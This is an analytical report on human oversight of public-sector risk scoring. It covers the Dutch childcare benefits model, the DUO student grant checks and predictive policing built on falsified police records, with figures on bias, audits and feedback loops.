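They propose fixing this through the harmonised standards, which should refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold deployers as well as providers to account. That research now includes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, on professionals who received advice from a discriminatory AI. A provider that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so whoever drafts the standard on oversight will largely decide whether a warning on the screen is enough.

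## The Dutch childcare benefits model, whose reviewers were not told why a family was flagged

In the Netherlands, parents who work or study can get back between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, depending on their income. The tax authority's benefits office pays the money in advance and calculates the exact entitlement after the year ends, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a system called the risk classification model to find applications for childcare and rent benefit that were likely to contain mistakes. The model passed these applications to officials, and only the officials could cut or stop a benefit.

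Laws against "solely" automated decisions are meant to produce this arrangement, in which software selects cases and a person decides them. Here it did not prevent discrimination by nationality. The model became part of a wider scandal in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### How the model chose applications

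The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reconstructed much of the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report on how the office used applicants' nationality. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) later gave parliament more detail in a letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

Staff built the first version in 2013 from a list of possible indicators and a set of past applications, most of which officials had checked by hand and judged correct or incorrect. The software identified values that were more common among the incorrect applications. For example, if mistakes were more common among families who lived over ten kilometres from their daycare centre, it could set a threshold there and add points to the score for longer distances. Some values lowered the score. The better an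 indicator distinguished correct from incorrect applications, the more it counted.

The childcare version used several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, the type of care, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. Paying only a small share of the childcare bill often weighed heavily. Another indicator recorded only whether someone had Dutch citizenship. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. Swedes and Ghanaians both counted as non-Dutch, which raised their scores. On the May 2018 scorecard, non-Dutch applicants scored nine points higher on this indicator than Dutch applicants.

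Each month, before the office paid out, the model converted every pending application's points into a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office aimed to have officials check everything above 0.8 and then work down the list as far as staffing allowed.

Staff regularly retrained the model on new examples, including applications it had selected and officials had then judged. They also added some randomly chosen applications, a sensible precaution against a feedback loop.

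### What the official had and lacked

The official received the application and could ask the parent for documents, but she was not given the score or the reason for the selection. She had to check whether the application met the legal requirements. During the review, a new applicant got no money, sometimes for months, and an existing claimant kept getting the old amount without any requested increase.

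She had only limited causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. She could clear a family, but she had no control over the model. Until the end of 2019, the office also applied the law so strictly that she could stop and reclaim an entire childcare benefit because a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. She may have had good intentions, but she worked for an employer with poor incentives. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its anti-fraud methods.

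The clearest failure was in epistemic access, because the reviewer could not see that the model had given non-Dutch applicants extra points. She could catch a wrong income or a contract that listed too many hours, and clear a family whose papers were in order. She might have noticed many foreign names in her pile, but she did not see the applications the model had passed over, so she could not compare the two groups. A pile with many low-income families would not have seemed unusual either, because those with high benefits would have been common in any check on large payments.

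Knowing why a family was flagged would have helped reviewers with individual files. If a reviewer had been told that a family lived forty kilometres from its daycare centre, she could have asked why, and cleared the file on learning that the centre was next to the mother's workplace. She could also have told parents which document would settle the matter. If the reason had been "not a Dutch citizen", any official could have learned from a single file that the model used nationality, and objected.

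Telling reviewers why a family was flagged would have helped much less with proxies. The model also used the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which Dutch authorities assign to residents. In a second letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) acknowledged that this was meant to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. An official who read "recent service number" could easily have taken it for a technical detail, and would still not have known how often the model flagged immigrants whose applications were correct.

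The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that because an official reviewed the selected applications, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions did not apply to them. Amnesty staff explain in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, that parents therefore had no right to meaningful information about the model's logic, since that right covers only fully automated decisions. When parents asked the official what they had done wrong, she often didn't know either. The case is a clear example of the loophole Green describes.

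### What officials did with the flags

The best evidence on the reviewers is a study by the benefits office, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Over the years the model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of these cases.

That figure doesn't vindicate the model, because a stopped benefit doesn't prove that the parent had no right to it. The office drew a sample that included 100 childcare cases that the model had selected and in which officials then stopped the benefit. Officials had asked 92 of these parents for documents, and 88 had sent nothing or not enough. The law required officials to send a reminder with a new deadline before stopping payment, but they did so in only 6 of the 88 cases. The finance ministry has also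 admitted that the office sometimes lost documents or recorded them badly. A decision of this kind could then go back into the model as an example of an incorrect application.

The 93,000 selections led to only about 3,700 objections. In the sample of 600 childcare files from the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and the office agreed with 46 of them. This suggests that many parents could supply information the first official had lacked. It doesn't mean that two-thirds of all the decisions were wrong, because the parents who complained presumably had the strongest cases.

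The study mainly examined whether officials treated the model's selections more harshly than applications selected by other checks. It compared 1,200 files from the model with 1,200 others and found no sign that they did. Officials telephoned the family or a third party, such as the daycare centre, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. The overall finding is some evidence against one form of automation bias, in which a computer's flag makes an official more severe. It is consistent with officials never having seen the score.

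But the office sampled equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each source, so the study cannot show whether officials stopped benefits more often after a flag from the model. The office also did not reassess whether any decision was right. The comparison check for rent benefit was unsuitable. The check for childcare benefit targeted families who received large amounts, and the office ran it on data prepared for the model, so it may have shared some of the model's skew.

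The one clear difference was in how often officials marked an applicant for "different treatment" after finishing a file. They did so in 233 of 600 childcare files from the model and 186 of 600 from the other check. The mark sent every later change or application from that person to manual review. The instructions did not settle when to use it, so much depended on the official. By using it, officials extended the effect of the original selection, although they rarely asked for new documents when these applicants came back.

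### Which skew was deliberate

Designers deliberately included nationality in the list of indicators, and the software then set its weight from past cases, so the indicator combined programmed bias with any skew in those cases. The ministry has given two reasons for including it. One was the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. The other was that, in the experience of staff, applicants without Dutch nationality found the forms difficult and made more mistakes. Officials also stressed that the indicator could never trigger a review by itself.

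The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens answered that citizenship did not reliably show who was entitled to the benefit. A Swedish parent registered in Utrecht has the same right to it as a Dutch one, as does a parent from outside the EU with a valid residence permit. The office could have used an indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status, but it never did. It therefore discriminated by treating comparable people differently without an objective justification. Even if foreign parents did make more mistakes, helping them with the form would have been fairer than delaying their payments.

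There is no evidence that anyone selected the past cases in order to disadvantage foreigners. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, Amnesty International argues that the self-learning mechanism reproduced the design flaws in a "discriminatory loop". This was a real risk, because officials' strict decisions became training examples. But the citizenship indicator lost predictive value as the model received more correct applications from non-Dutch parents. The ministry thinks clearer information in other languages may have helped these parents apply correctly. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The loop could still have worked through income, the age of the service number or other indicators, and nobody has been able to reconstruct the model well enough to rule that out.

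The most clearly deliberate use of nationality was in searches that staff ran without a model. In January 2014, staff looking for organised fraud searched for every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The original tip concerned 120 to 150 people whose tax returns, filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, contained false deductions for donations. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not find out why staff then searched for everyone with that nationality. The staff's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, staff pulled the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months and classed 246 of them as risky.

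The office said that a shared nationality could be a sign of a close-knit group, and therefore of organised fraud. The data protection authority found nothing in the office's searches to support this, and no evidence that nationality had ever helped an investigation. The tax authority admitted that it had gone too far.

Whether any of this was racial discrimination is disputed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish that the office meant to distinguish by race or ethnic origin, or that such an effect was foreseeable. Amnesty International calls the model racial profiling, which does not require intent under international standards, but it also infers that prejudice motivated the tax authority. That inference is stronger for the manual work, in which officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest" and picked them out by hand. People from the Dutch Caribbean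 generally hold Dutch nationality, so the model's citizenship indicator would have counted them as Dutch. The officials therefore added a bias against them that the indicator did not have.

### The harm and how it came to light

Parents had to repay all or part of their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages ended. If the authority considered parents fraudulent and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Poorer families receive higher benefits, so they were more likely to owe more than this. The model selected 26,054 childcare applications, of which 3,085 (about 12%) led to this label.

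The model was only one of the ways families came to receive this treatment. In the 2024 sample, excluding files chosen because the parent was already a recognised victim of the scandal, recognised victims accounted for 146 of the 500 childcare files selected by the model and 145 of the 500 selected by the other check. What happened after selection seems to have affected a family's chances of becoming a victim at least as much as the selection method did.

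The deputy national ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, the deputy accepted that the rules were not designed to discriminate but warned that they could have that effect. In April 2017 someone told the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that the office might be processing applicants' second nationalities. The tax authority replied in July that it held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. It withdrew the statement in April 2019, during an on-site investigation by the data protection authority. The national ombudsman had meanwhile criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that journalists at RTL and the newspaper Trouw had brought the suspected ethnic profiling to public attention. A parliamentary committee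 concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice.

In a 2020 report, the data protection authority found three violations: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using the citizenship indicator, and using nationality in fraud searches. It judged the last two discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

The ministry has admitted that the office evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but did not properly examine who it was selecting until late 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in 2022 that analysts had compared about 79,000 people whom officials reviewed between 2014 and 2019 with all benefit recipients. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those reviewed. Part of this has an innocent explanation, since low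 earners receive the largest benefits. But the office had the data to make the same comparison every month. The ministry also discovered that other teams had used the risk scores in fraud and terrorism-financing investigations, contrary to what it had told parliament four months earlier.

### Compensation and the next model

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 some 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received payment. The model had selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were recognised victims by the time of the 2024 study. The government had still not decided by then whether people should be compensated separately for being selected by a discriminatory model.

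The office permanently shut the model down in July 2020. It has since dropped a letter that combined the reminder with the decision to stop payment, and deleted "different treatment" marks more than a year old. In 2021 it tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications. The replacement used fixed indicators, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession. Officials knew why it had selected an application and told the applicant. By December 2024 the office was running a second pilot of a selection model for rent benefit but had not finished the human rights assessment.

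Telling officials the reason for a flag is an improvement, and for a rule about changing rents it may be all they need. But this is still the office's own policy, and the EU's AI Act would probably not require it for a model with fixed, hand-written indicators.

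## The Dutch student grant checks, where manual selection increased the bias

Unlike the officials who reviewed Dutch childcare benefit applications, the employees who checked student grants saw the risk score, along with the student's name, address and course, and could depart from it. Their choices widened the gap the score had created between students of Dutch origin and students with roots outside Europe.

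The education agency DUO pays the grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students live at home but collect it by registering at the address of a friend or relative. From 2012 to 2023, DUO looked for these students using a risk score, manual selection and home visits.

### From score to home visit

The fullest description of the process is in Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. The score was a fixed formula with no machine learning:

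risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depended on the type of education. It was 1.2 for basic vocational courses, 1.1 for advanced vocational courses, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R₂ came from a table that combined the student's age with the distance between the student's and parents' postcodes. Younger students and those living closer to their parents got more points. R₃ was an adjustment based on the ages at which the student had left home and moved to the current address.

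DUO sorted scores, which ran from 0 to 180, into bands. A score of 80 or more counted as very high, 60 to 79 as high and 40 to 59 as average (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*). If R₂ and R₃ add up to 70 for each of two students of the same age who live equally far from their parents, the one at a research university scores 56 (average) and the one on a basic vocational course scores 84 (very high).

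DUO split the scored list by region and gave each part to an employee. The employee first removed students the instructions excluded, such as couples, single parents and residents of student houses. They then worked down from the highest score, looked up who else lived at each address and how large the home was, and picked students for a visit. They could move a lower-scoring student up the list if the living situation looked odd. The number they picked depended on how many visits DUO had arranged with outside firms in that region.

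A firm made the visit and reported to DUO, which decided whether the student had misused the grant. If it found misuse, DUO could reclaim the money and fine the student, who could object.

### How neutral criteria became proxies

The criteria came from a pilot that began in the Twente region in 2009. Officials and investigators chose them using experience, what they called common sense, and patterns they found by searching lists of students by hand. DUO set the weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, but nobody recorded how it had selected those students. If investigators had picked them as suspicious, the weights would have reproduced the investigators' habits.

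Origin is not one of the criteria, and DUO holds no data on it. Statistics Netherlands does, and in May 2024 it supplied group totals covering more than 300,000 grant recipients in five different years. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses these totals. In 2014, 22.0% of the 248,650 recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one of their parents were born outside Europe. The share was 63.3% on basic vocational courses and 13.2% at research universities. It was more than 40% among recipients who lived within a kilometre of their parents (but not in the same postcode), compared with 11.1% among those who lived more than 50 kilometres away.

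The extra points for vocational students and for short distances therefore raised the scores of migrants and their children on average. The formula also treated younger students as riskier, and students with a non-European background tended to be older, but this only partly offset the effect of the other two criteria.

An employee reading one file could hardly have noticed the bias, because "Vocational course, aged 18, lives 900 metres from her parents" looks like a sensible reason to check whether someone has really moved out. Algorithm Audit also found no sign that members of parliament, auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO about bias, even though the criteria had been public since 2012 in letters to parliament and court judgments. DUO re-examined the profile after the childcare benefits scandal and concluded that it did not discriminate directly. It does not seem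 to have looked into indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

### Did the criteria predict misuse?

A rule that affects one group more than another can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. So it matters whether the score helped find misuse. DUO and government auditors had drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017, which is the right way to test this because the students were not chosen for looking suspicious.

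The 2014 sample contained 387 students, 14 of whom had misused the grant. Distance from the parents' home did somewhat predict misuse. Five of the 21 students who lived within a kilometre of their parents (again outside the same postcode) had misused the grant, as had 5 of the 31 who lived two to five kilometres away, but none of the 137 who lived more than 50 kilometres away had. The misuse rate was 14.3% in the top two risk bands and 2.1% among everyone else.

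The 2017 sample of 293 contained only vocational students, because the government had abolished the grant for new students in higher education in 2015. Eleven had misused the grant. The misuse rate was 1.8% in the top two bands and 4.9% in the others, the reverse of what the score predicted, although the difference could easily be chance. Algorithm Audit also found that the distance effect in the 2014 sample was no longer significant when it looked only at vocational students. DUO therefore had little statistical basis for scoring the students who made up nearly all of its later checks, but it kept using the same formula until 2023.

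### What the employees added

The main results are for 2014, the last year in which students of all types could make a new claim for the grant. Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high or very high score, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected by hand. The table shows where the figure of 6.2 comes from.

| Risk band, 2014 | Students | Share with non-European background | Selected for a check | Share with non-European background among those selected | Selection ratio to Dutch origin |
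|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2,400 | 73.9% | 5.5 |
| Average to very low | 171,810 | 15.3% | 640 | 25.0% | 1.8 |
| Unknown | 34,050 | 38.3% | 140 | 60.0% | 2.3 |
| All students | 248,650 | 22.0% | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |

The selections in the three bands add up to 3,180, not the reported total of 2,810, apparently because that total leaves out about 375 checks without a known outcome. The "unknown" band contains students for whom DUO had no parental address, many of them refugees or other migrants.

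In the high band, employees selected about 11.5% of the students with a non-European background and about 2.1% of the students of Dutch origin, a ratio of 5.5. Students with a non-European background were also twice as likely to be in that band, so they were 11 times as likely (2.0 × 5.5) to be both scored high and selected. The overall ratio is lower, at 6.2, because employees also picked students from the other bands, where the gap was smaller. Roughly half of the selected students of Dutch origin came from those bands, compared with about one in eight of the selected students with a non-European background.

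The same figures roughly show how much of the gap came from the score. If employees had selected students with a non-European background at the same rates as students of Dutch origin in the same band, their higher scores alone would have made them about 1.4 times as likely to be selected. They were actually 6.2 times as likely, and the rest of the gap arose in the manual step. This estimate slightly understates the effect of the score, because employees started with the highest scores and scores also differ within a band. But students with a non-European background made up only 43.5% of the very high band, so picking at random from that band would not have produced a share of 73.9%.

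In 2019 the score seems to have contributed little to the bias. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high score, partly because so many of them were in the "unknown" band, although the children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among the high scores. Yet employees selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The ratio was 3.6 in the high band and 4.2 in the lower bands, although employees selected only about 60 students from the lower bands.

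### Instructions or prejudice

Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual employees were prejudiced, and suggests that the work instructions may have caused the bias. The instructions told employees to look for students registered near their parents, with relatives, with a family that had small children, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident. An 18-year-old who moves in with an aunt around the corner because her parents' flat is full meets several of these conditions, but may be honest about where she lives.

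The instructions also told employees to consider distance from the parents' home, which the score already included. An employee who thought she was adding her own judgement was often applying the same criterion again. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had an average score 3.7 times the general average, but their chance of selection was 8.3 times the average. For those up to a kilometre away, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8.

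Some exclusions may have had a similar effect. DUO stopped checking student houses after it investigated 366 residents in Groningen in 2013 and found little misuse. Visits to these houses were also difficult, both practically and legally. The decision was reasonable, but if students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in student houses, it took many of them off the list. The regional quotas could have had this effect too, if DUO arranged more visits in cities with large migrant populations.

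Prejudice is still a possible explanation, because employees saw each student's first name and surname, which often suggest where a family comes from. Employees who followed a high score more readily when the name was foreign (selective adherence) would produce figures like those in the table, but so would employees who faithfully followed the instructions. Group totals cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and Algorithm Audit did not set out to determine how the skew arose, so its failure to find prejudice is only weak evidence that there was none. A better test would give employees the same files with and without names. As a possible remedy, Algorithm Audit suggested hiding the names and showing employees only the score and the relevant characteristics.

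Whatever the cause, the employee could not see the result, because nobody gave her selection rates by origin and DUO did not calculate them.

### What the visits found

Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong. Nearly all grant recipients were honest, so this is close to the ratio between the two groups' wrongful flag rates. In 2014 DUO cleared 1,570 of the students it had checked, and 45.5% of those cleared had a non-European background.

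They made up an even larger share, 86.3%, of the 1,240 students whom DUO found to have misused the grant. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checking and compares the process to a magnifying glass.

That explanation is correct but incomplete. The same figures imply that about 60% of the checks on students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of the checks on all other students. If the checks had been equally successful in both groups, students with a non-European background would have accounted for 63% of the misuse findings, not 86%. Economists sometimes use success rates like these to test for discrimination, because officials who need less suspicion to search one group should find wrongdoing less often in that group. By that test, the employees were not selecting students with a non-European background on weaker grounds.

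This result deserves caution because DUO itself decided whether a student had misused the grant, and nobody has been able to examine whether the visitors or the officials who read their reports treated the groups differently. An inspector may, for example, be quicker to doubt that a student lives with his uncle than that he lives in a rented room. The result also doesn't change the burden on honest students, who were still three times as likely to get a visit from an inspector.

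It is unknown whether students with a non-European background really misused the grant more often, because the random samples were too small. A sample of 387 would contain about 85 such students, and only three of them would have misused the grant if they did so at the general rate. According to the sample-size formula, distinguishing a misuse rate of 3% from one of 6% requires about 745 students per group, which would take a random sample of roughly 3,400 recipients. DUO carried out 3,179 checks in 2014, so it could have nearly reached that number by choosing one year's visits at random.

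### Objections that succeeded equally often

Students with a non-European background filed between 79% and 85% of the objections in the four years with data. In 2014, their share of objections was about the same as their share of misuse findings, so they seem to have been about as inclined to object as other students. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

This is good evidence that officials treated students evenly at that step. But each objection concerns only one student, so officials could handle every objection fairly while their colleagues kept visiting one group six times as often as another.

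Lawyers were better placed to notice because they could compare many clients' cases. In 2023 they told journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Higher Education Press Agency that 367 of the 376 students they had helped in such cases (97.6%) had a migration background. This share was even higher than in the official figures, possibly because the students who hired these lawyers were not typical. The count was crude, but it prompted questions in parliament, and DUO stopped using the profile to select students.

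### Looking for a skew without ethnic data

Holstege and colleagues used DUO's data to test a way of finding bias when an agency has no records of ethnic origin. Their tool looks for groups that a system treats differently, without anyone naming the groups beforehand.

The tool starts with all students in one cluster and uses a measure of how each student was treated, in this case whether their score was high. At each step it takes the cluster in which that measure varies most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small. Any search for the most unusual cluster will find some difference by chance, so the researchers built the clusters from 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%. They also used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

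The tool divided 214,599 students, excluding those in the "unknown" band, into three clusters. The first contained only research university students, typically living far from their parents, and 3% of them had high scores. In the large middle cluster, which included many students from universities of applied sciences, 19% had high scores. The last cluster contained 35,042 students, more of them in vocational education and living near their parents, and 50% had high scores. Using the national statistics, the researchers estimated that 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in the three clusters, respectively, had a non-European background.

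The tool therefore identified the right students. But the test was fairly easy, because the tool received the same three characteristics that the formula used. Anyone who had read the formula could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score high. Someone still had to find out who those students were, which required the data on origin that the tool is meant to do without. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems fair. The tool would be more useful on a complicated model whose formula nobody can read.

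It also measured only the score, and most of the skew arose later. The method works with other measures, so DUO could run it on the employees' selections too.

Another option is to let a statistics office do the comparison. Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, a 2026 annex to a letter from the Dutch interior ministry, describes a "selectivity scan" that government economists developed in 2025 with Statistics Netherlands and the employee insurance agency UWV. The scan links an agency's selections to data on migration background or sex without showing the agency those data. It also covers inequalities that come from human selection, which a test of the formula alone would miss, so it is much closer to what a government needs for a process like DUO's. The ministry was examining how to offer the scan to the whole government, and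 agreed that more research is needed on how automated risk selection affects the way staff handle a file.

### Apology and compensation

In March 2024, before the figures on origin existed, DUO's director-general and the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. A study by the accountancy firm PwC had used migration statistics by postcode and could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally. Algorithm Audit had refused to use postcodes because students may differ too much from their neighbours. Data from Statistics Netherlands settled the question of equal treatment two months after the apology.

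The government announced a compensation plan of €61 million and repaid fines. The formula had scored more than 350,000 students over the years. In 2017, DUO estimated that undetected misuse among vocational students cost €3.75 million a year. The loss would presumably have been higher without any checks, but the compensation plan shows how expensive it can be to discover a bias ten years late.

### Random checks as an alternative

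Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further than recommending better monitoring and calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a rule. Amnesty argues that such systems single people out for resembling past offenders rather than for anything they have done. In its view, better data would not solve this, because records reflect the society and institutions that produced them, and because the choice of what to predict builds in an agency's priorities. It also considers a human in the loop an insufficient safeguard.

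DUO's samples partly support this argument. In 2014, distance did help to predict misuse, so it would be too strong to call the profile pseudoscience, as some of the scholars Amnesty cites call such systems. But even in the most suspicious distance group, 16 of the 21 students in the sample were entitled to their grant. The label is harder to dismiss for the vocational students of 2017.

Dutch case law has been more permissive. The Central Appeals Tribunal, which hears social security appeals, allows risk profiling under certain conditions as a way to use limited resources effectively. It requires "very weighty reasons" for a profile aimed at people born in a particular country. A formula based on distance and education doesn't use country of birth, so it appears to avoid the stricter test.

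The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, set up by the government after the childcare benefits scandal, sided with the critics in 2026. According to *State Commission*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, it recommends ending data-driven profiling in public services and either drawing random samples or checking everyone. The commission says these methods are easier to explain, carry less risk of discrimination and save the government from costly repairs later. It says an agency that still wants to profile should first show that this is necessary and proportionate, and assess whether it has discriminatory effects.

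Random checks find far fewer cases of misuse. In 2014 DUO found misuse in 38.9% of the checks it targeted and in 3.6% of the random sample. If it had chosen all 3,179 checks at random, it would have found about 115 cases instead of 1,238. But every recipient would have had the same 1.3% chance of a check, and no employee would have had to decide whose household looked odd. DUO could not visit 250,000 students at home, so checking everyone would require a lighter method, such as asking each student for a rental contract.

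Random selection would make bias in the visit and the decision that follows much easier to measure, because the choice of students could no longer cause differences in outcomes. It would not remove that bias. An agency unwilling to give up targeting could reserve part of its visits for a random sample every year. With such a sample, DUO would also have learned by 2017 or soon after that its formula had stopped working.

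DUO is building a new system to detect misuse of the grant, and the education minister, Rianne Letschert, has promised an independent review before it starts. The review's usefulness will depend largely on what the reviewers test. Reviewers who examined only the risk score in 2019 would have found students with a non-European background slightly less likely to be rated high risk, and might well have approved it.

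## Falsified and unlawful police records as data for predictive policing

Crime prediction software learns mainly from records that police officers write. If officers invent incidents, talk victims out of filing complaints or make unlawful arrests, the software can send their colleagues to the wrong streets or people. The officer who reviews a forecast works for the same department that produced the records.

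### Forecasting places and people

A place-based system estimates where crime will happen in a given period. PredPol, which Los Angeles police began using in 2011, marked small boxes on a map for each half of the day, using the type, place and time of crimes recorded over ten years. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the department used PredPol for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles, and officers visited the boxes when they had no calls to answer. In the underlying model, each crime temporarily raises the expected crime rate in the same area, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

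A person-based system estimates who will be involved in a crime, as offender or victim. In 2012, Chicago police began using one called the Strategic Subject List to estimate who would shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs, which included age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and how often the person had been a victim of a shooting or assault. Everyone police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, even for a non-violent misdemeanour, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not.

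### Thirteen jurisdictions with documented misconduct

*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined whether predictive policing systems could have learned from police misconduct. It identified thirteen American jurisdictions, including New York, New Orleans and Chicago, that had developed or used crime prediction during periods of corrupt, racially biased or illegal policing documented by government investigations, court-monitored settlements or similar processes. In nine, records from those periods were available to train or inform the software. For the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

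Police departments and vendors disclose little about their data, so this doesn't prove that nine systems used tainted records. Richardson and colleagues had strong evidence of such use only in Chicago. They also chose places with known misconduct, so nine out of thirteen is not an estimate for all American policing.

"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" uses the term "dirty data" for both falsified records and accurate records of biased policing. In a survey, more than a hundred retired New York police captains and higher-ranking officers described intense pressure to show falling crime, which led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. Some New York officers also planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. The figures therefore understated serious crime and overstated what police achieved on the street.

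Even accurate records can mislead if officers search mainly in one neighbourhood, just as the rent office's investigators visited mostly one district. Reports from the public also have gaps, because people who distrust the police are less likely to call them.

PredPol's developer says it leaves out drug offences and traffic citations because they depend on officers' discretion. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers use discretion in recording other crimes too. They note that Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, but have no evidence that PredPol used those records. The objection is weaker for car theft, because owners have their own reasons to report it and police have less room to reclassify it.

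### Chicago's list

The US Department of Justice examined Chicago police records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional conduct that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents. Video contradicted some officers' reports, and some inaccurate reports had led to false arrests and convictions. A report by the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois found many unlawful stops, disproportionately of Black residents. The Chicago police were building and using their list in the same years. By 2017, 56% of Black men under thirty in Chicago had a score.

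Most of the inputs came from arrests, and the department counted an arrest whether or not it led to a conviction. If a court reviewed a case and acquitted a man because the officer's account was false, the arrest could still raise his score because the model did not use the verdict. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended treating arrests that led to convictions differently from those that did not.

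A common criticism of the list looks doubtful. Richardson and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been victims of crime, but the inspector general says that everyone with a score had at least one arrest. The analysts may have counted only the types of arrest that appeared in the public data.

### Equal crime, unequal records

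Suppose a city has two districts with equal crime, and honest records would show 50 incidents in each. In district A, officers with a quota write up ten incidents that never happened. In district B, a commander persuades ten victims not to file complaints. The records now show 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. After that, the police keep honest records, but only of the crimes that patrols come across.

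The software sends each patrol to one district at random, with chances in proportion to the records. The next recorded incident has a 60% chance of coming from A, which would give A 61 of 101 records, and a 40% chance of coming from B, which would leave A with 60 of 101. A's expected share is therefore

(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) ÷ 101 = 60.6 ÷ 101 = 60%

The same calculation applies at every later step, so A's expected share stays at 60% however much data the city collects. If the police instead always patrol the district with the most records, they never return to district B. After 100 new incidents, A has 160 of 200 records, or 80%, and after 900 it has 96%. If the police had split their patrols evenly, those 900 incidents would have brought A's share down to about 51%.

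This feedback loop is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch. All 900 new reports are true, so checking them would reveal nothing, and the twenty original alterations are a tiny part of the file.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the proportional case as an urn of coloured balls. Drawing a ball sends a patrol to the district of that colour, and a recorded crime adds another ball of the same colour. If two districts have equal crime, each one's long-run share of patrols is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the first district's share averages 60%. It would end up between 55% and 65% in roughly two-thirds of such cities, and at or below 50% in only about one in fifty.

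They also prove that if crime rates differ slightly, say 10% in one district and 11% in the other, proportional patrols will eventually all go to the district with more crime, though this can take a very long time. By a rough calculation with their model, starting from 50 records in each district, it would take about 7,000 new records for the busier district to reach a 60% share and more than a trillion for it to reach 90%. The danger is much more immediate when a department always patrols the top-ranked areas.

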